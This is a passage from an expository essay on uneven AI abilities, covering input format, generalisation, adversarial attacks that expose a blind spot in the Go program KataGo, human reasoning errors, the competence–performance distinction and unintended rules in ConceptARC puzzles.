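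The networks' average prediction error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences they gave roughly the odds for the wrong mode. In a later set of networks, most of the boards they misread had a slot-1 total close to the boundary between two categories.

Other comparisons kept the training data the same. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. When the same totals came as ordinary numbers, the networks misread 317, 121 and 10. Gaps in the training data can't explain that difference, so the format of the input can matter even when no information is missing.

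In another test, Tsiokos took networks that calculated every total correctly and trained them only on predicting the odds. After one training step, they calculated the totals correctly for 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences. This shows that training for one purpose can damage another ability, but Tsiokos did not measure Shu and Wei's effort shares. The study is a single preprint, and it tests networks with about 40,000 parameters, not large language models.

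### Weaker generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that models generalise far worse than people. If he is right, uneven training would leave large gaps in a model's abilities, because the model could not extend what it had learned as far as a person could.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) gives an example of poor generalisation in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model read a short program and an output, and had to find several inputs that would produce that output. After reinforcement learning, it was right about 90 per cent of the time on programs it had not seen in training. It still scored above 80 per cent when it had to find more inputs, but only 6 per cent on programs whose inputs and outputs differed in length.

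On familiar kinds of problem, the model usually worked backwards from the output. On the three hardest test sets, it did this in fewer than half of its answers and often tried one combination of digits after another until it ran out of tokens. Pang and Wang then replaced some of the training problems with ones that had only a single solution. Although these were less like the test problems, they encouraged the model to work backwards and greatly improved its results. Poor generalisation may therefore depend partly on the choice of training problems, not only on a fixed weakness in the model.

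This experiment has no human participants, so it does not test Sutskever's comparison. A direct test would give people and models a task new to both and record how many examples each needed to reach the same accuracy. Both would then try an altered version without further examples. If Sutskever is right, models should need more examples than people and lose more accuracy on the altered version, even when the format suits the models.

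The main difficulty is finding a task that is equally new to people and models, because they start with very different experience. The unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 come close, but the steep rise in models' scores on them during 2026 could reflect better generalisation, more training on similar games, or both.

### What data and tools could change

The proposed causes have different remedies:

| Cause | More training data | Better tools | What could remain |
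|---|---|---|---|
| Few verifiable rewards | Helps if developers can build a check or a good reward model | Automatic checks can catch some errors in use | Tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is |
| Unsuitable input format | Can teach spellings, but can't restore lost visual detail | Code can count letters, and a zoom tool can enlarge a picture | Failure to notice that a tool is needed |
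| Gaps in coverage | Reduces errors, especially if it targets the gaps | Search can supply missing facts | Tasks that nobody anticipated |
| Competition for training effort | May help one ability at the expense of another | Can replace some neglected skills | Trade-offs between abilities with little in common |
| Weak generalisation | Extends the range of familiar tasks | Can replace some skills, but not the judgement of how to approach a new task | Errors outside the familiar range |

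Tools are the most promising way to fix letter-counting errors, and targeted data is the most promising way to fill gaps in coverage. Neither would necessarily improve generalisation, although Pang and Wang's result suggests that choosing better training problems might.

### The human yardstick

Some of the unevenness comes from using people as the standard. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy argues that human brains developed for survival in a tribe, while training shapes models to imitate text, earn rewards in maths puzzles and win users' votes. There is little reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for both. A pocket calculator would also look very uneven by human standards, because it can multiply large numbers but can't read a clock.

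This most affects comparisons between different subjects, such as Olympiad mathematics and clock reading. It matters much less when researchers compare one model's results on tasks that the same method would solve. For example, the score of Pang and Wang's model fell from about 90 to 6 per cent on problems that still asked it to reverse a short program, and that drop does not depend on what people find difficult.

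## Whether a failure shows missing understanding

Many people would conclude from its failures that Pang and Wang's model never understood how to reverse a program. Their argument has a simple form:

1. Anyone who understands a task can handle trivial changes to it.
2. Language models fail when someone makes trivial changes to a task.
3. Therefore language models do not understand the task.

The second premise is true of some models and some changes, but not in general. Changing only the names barely affected average scores on GSM-Symbolic, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4 per cent of the families in Humanity's First Exam.

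How often a model must fail before we can conclude that it lacks understanding depends on how the first premise is read. If understanding a task means handling every trivial change to it, one failure is enough, but hardly any person would pass that test. A few failures found by searching are weak evidence if understanding only means handling most such changes. Critics who hold models to the strict standard and people to the loose one make the argument look stronger than it is.

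What counts as trivial also depends on who is judging. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a demand people hardly notice may be substantial for a model, depending on how the model works. A shuffled alphabet is an example. If the standard is what people find easy, applying the first premise partly measures how closely a system resembles a person.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go is a good test of the first premise because the best programs are far stronger than any human player. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the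 program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a fixed version of KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs.

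The attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned to do this from game records and played without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other strong programs have the same weakness.

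The developer of KataGo responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against that version when it used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

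| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, to December 2023 | A trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | A newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | An adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

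The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But each defended program did much better against earlier attacks than against new ones, even when the new attack was just another ring of slightly different shape. People find all of these rings about equally easy to defend against.

KataGo's developer suspected that the weakness came from its convolutional network. This type of network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. They now consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only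 against copies of itself may seldom reach the positions it misjudges. They did not test this by training a program another way, and the cause could also be something common to deep learning in general.

KataGo's overall skill is hard to call shallow, since it beats professionals in positions it has never seen. But the failure is more than an occasional mistake, because extra search reduces the losses without eliminating them, and training on some rings carries over poorly to others. KataGo seems to lack a general way to judge whether a ring is safe, which a novice can learn from a short explanation. A system can therefore understand most of a subject deeply and still lack one simple concept. The first premise holds for Go only if understanding the game means understanding every part of it.

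The comparison with human players is also uneven. KataGo stayed the same while the attacker practised against it, whereas a professional who lost a ring of stones would be more careful in the next game. No one can search for a person's blind spots by playing game after game against a copy that never learns. People may have similar blind spots, although being able to fix them after one loss is a real advantage.

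### Errors that people make

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's. This error, which psychologists call the Moses illusion, shows that people can miss a false premise without lacking the knowledge to notice it. Three of the four models in Golsefid's tests made a similar mistake when they calculated answers to questions with impossible premises. Pictures altered to fool a neural network can also influence people who see them briefly, although people normally have longer to look.

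Logic problems allow a closer comparison, because researchers have given the same ones to people and models. Most people see that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, it does not follow that some students are professors. They are much more likely to accept the same invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, such as that some students write essays. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect.

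In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and five language models, including GPT-3.5, three kinds of newly written problems. On simple comparisons of size, both people and models did well, and content did not significantly affect accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models were more accurate when the logical answer was also believable.

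The third task was a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over the D, and also the 7, because a D behind it would break the rule. People often choose the 3 instead of the 7, but nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. They do better when the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16" and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

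Content effects also appeared here, and they were clear in people and three of the models but less certain in the other two. Overall, people did no better than chance. The slowest 15 per cent of them, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people.

People and models resemble each other only partly. On the card puzzle, people more often chose the two cards named in the rule, while models more often chose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same arguments tended to be hard for both people and models, even after controlling for the type of argument, but the relationship was weak. If their test statistic comes from an ordinary regression, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26.

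These results count against the strict version of the first premise. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract card puzzles. If failing after a change of subject matter proved a lack of understanding, most mathematicians would not understand the word "if". One could accept a milder conclusion, that people reason well about conditional rules mainly in familiar settings.

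But similar errors need not have similar causes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Alternatively, people and models may both have learned to rely on what is usually true because this usually helps. Only the second explanation would suggest that people and models reason similarly.

### Are human errors more predictable and easier to correct?

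One reply is that humans make different kinds of errors. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar tasks, but that this isn't true of AI systems. She describes the mistakes AI systems make as bizarre and unpredictable. People can also usually see a mistake like the one about Moses as soon as someone points it out.

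Whether an error is predictable depends on who is predicting it. McCoy's team correctly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse on rare tasks and unlikely answers before testing it. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in Humanity's First Exam fell mostly into a few families, and Prunty and colleagues found that different AI systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Model errors are therefore far from random, but they are hard to predict for someone who expects models and people to find the same things easy. This unpredictability is a serious problem for users, but it doesn't show that the model lacks understanding.

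The evidence about correction is mixed and mostly indirect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected its car wash answer after Jo's follow-up question, but solved examples did not help Llama 3 8B with GSM-NoOp problems. A corrected answer is weak evidence of understanding if the question reveals the solution, or if the model would change any answer that someone challenged.

A proper test would give people and models the same correction and then measure their accuracy on new problems with the same trap. It would also challenge some of their right answers to see whether they abandon them too easily. Models should also be tested in a new conversation, because a correction usually works only while it stays in the prompt. People might do less well than the Moses example suggests. Lampinen and colleagues offered their second group of participants a bonus for solving the card puzzle, and performance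 did not improve significantly.

### Competence, performance and fair comparison

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in linguistics in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but limited memory or attention keeps them from applying it. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

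The distinction has changed what psychologists believe about infants. Babies who drop their toys may know that objects fall but have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, so they evidently expected unsupported objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing removed the obvious physical obstacle, his failure was better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

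Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people with machines:

- Give machines human-like limits. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, for example, while an image program may receive a picture that is equally sharp everywhere.
- Give people machine-like limits. If a program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, people should choose from the same list.
- Adapt the task to each, so that both have a suitable way to show the ability, as psychologists did for infants.

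A dispute about nested sentences shows how much these conditions matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at harder sentences of this type. But according to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got no introduction to the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better. They also handled deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

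The original comparison therefore did not show that models lacked the grammar. The examples might have taught the models something about the task rather than only explaining it, but so might the training that people received. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar problem with tests of whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. A child may fail because the wording is confusing, and a model without instruction training may fail because it can't answer in the required format.

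### When the distinction excuses too much

The distinction offers an excuse for any failure if a defender can blame some unknown obstacle.

Millière and Rathkopf limit this defence with two conditions. The supposed obstacle must reduce performance, which an experiment can check, and it must be separate from the ability in question. For example, judging sentences on request is separate from following grammar, so a model can fail at judging sentences and still be competent at following grammar.

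The second condition is harder to apply when people disagree about what the ability includes. The irrelevant clause in the kiwi problem is an obstacle if the problem tests arithmetic, but ignoring it is part of the task if the problem tests whether a model understands word problems. Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by defining the ability before they see the results.

A third condition is that the help must not supply the ability being tested. MAKER, for example, gave the model the rule for solving Tower of Hanoi, so its success is not evidence that the model could have found the rule on its own. One check is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If that system also succeeds, the help has probably replaced the ability.

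KataGo still often lost its rings of stones when researchers gave it far more search than it needs to beat professionals, so a lack of computation does not explain these losses.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers can also look for competence by asking a model to explain the rule behind its answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Mitchell, one of the researchers, lists the paper as due to appear at the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

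In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the least frequent colours, sorting them by their code numbers and taking the one with the second-smallest number. The numbers only represented the colours as text, but this rule fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. Beger and colleagues call such a rule "correct-unintended".

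With the puzzles presented as text, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 per cent and people solved 73 per cent. However, about 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's right answers. On this evidence, accuracy alone overestimates how often o3 grasped the intended idea.

The size of the difference is uncertain, because for about 19 per cent of people's right answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People gave a right answer with a clearly intended rule on about 54 per cent of all puzzles, but the true figure could be as high as 68 per cent. For o3, the figure was at most about 55 per cent. People also saw pictures, while the models saw grids of numbers. Under Firestone's second rule, a fair test would also give some people the numbers, and those people might find similar numerical patterns.

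An unintended rule can still be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method must resemble the human one to count as real competence. They would judge a method by how general it is. Claude's rule would fail that test, since new code numbers for the same colours could change its answer. Beger and colleagues classified rules mainly by whether they matched the intended idea, so their figures do not directly measure how well each rule would generalise.

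The result reversed when the models saw pictures. o3 solved 29.2 per cent of the puzzles but gave the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8 per cent and gave the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy underestimates the models' competence here.

This seems to conflict with the work on potemkin understanding, where a correct definition followed by a wrong application counted against the model. Whether a wrong application shows missing understanding should depend on why it happened. With pictures, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, and access to image-processing tools through Python raised o3's accuracy from 5.6 to 29.2 per cent. Poor vision therefore explains at least some of the errors, but it can't explain why GPT-4o described a rhyme scheme correctly and then chose a word that did not rhyme.

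### What different researchers mean by understanding

Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that inconsistency and unhumanlike errors show that any internal model of the world in language models is unlike ours. She connects this to differences in learning, since people have bodies, act on the world and care about the results. Her conclusion could be correct even if language models have some other kind of understanding.

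Ilya Sutskever instead argues from models' success. According to Mitchell, he holds that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, and that networks acquire one as they learn to predict text. She also mentions Geoffrey Hinton when describing researchers who take this optimistic view. The taxi-route experiment is a reason for caution about inferring understanding from good prediction, because that network's predictions were near-perfect but its map was incoherent. But Sutskever also believes that models generalise far worse than people, so he evidently thinks understanding can have large gaps.

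The philosopher Cameron Buckner is more concerned with the human standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", his term for the bias of judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Expecting a model to reason about abstract rules without any influence from their content is an example, since the card puzzle shows that content influences people too. Buckner has also asked whether the patterns behind adversarial images are real features of the world that people can't see or artefacts of the way networks process data.

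Mitchell and David Krakauer suggested in 2023 that there may be several kinds of understanding, each with its own strengths and limits. A related view is that understanding comes in degrees. A driver, a mechanic and an engineer all understand a car to some extent, and each would fail on different questions. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

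These views weaken the inference from a failure to a total lack of understanding, but they can be made to fit too many results. Saying that a model "partly understands" addition is informative only if we can use it to predict which sums the model will get right. It is more useful to say that the model adds reliably in base ten but not in base nine, even when told the rule. People who disagree about what "understanding" means can still accept that description.

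### Is distribution shift really an alternative?

Handling unfamiliar cases is much of what people mean by understanding. A pupil who fails an exam because they can solve only the types of problem practised in class has not fully understood the lesson. So even if a model fails only on cases unlike its training data, as the distribution-shift reading holds, its understanding may still be incomplete.

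How much a failure on an unfamiliar case matters depends on what the case requires. A model that fails because it never encountered a particular fact may still understand the subject. In base-nine addition, however, GPT-4 had the information it needed. The prompt stated the base, GPT-4 passed 90 per cent of the comprehension checks, and the only further requirement was to carry at nine instead of ten. The rarity of base nine in its training data explains why GPT-4 failed, but accepting that explanation means accepting that GPT-4 could not reliably apply the general idea of carrying.

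The same failure can therefore involve both distribution shift and missing competence. The two readings still differ on whether GPT-4's correct base-ten answers came from memorised cases and shortcuts or, as its accuracy on four-digit sums suggests, from a sound method that it could not adapt.

Further training also helps to distinguish missing competence from a mere gap in the range of examples, since practice should repair the gap. KataGo practiced with ring positions, but new attackers still found rings that it misjudged. Missing competence is therefore the better explanation for that one concept, even though KataGo is superhuman at the rest of the game.
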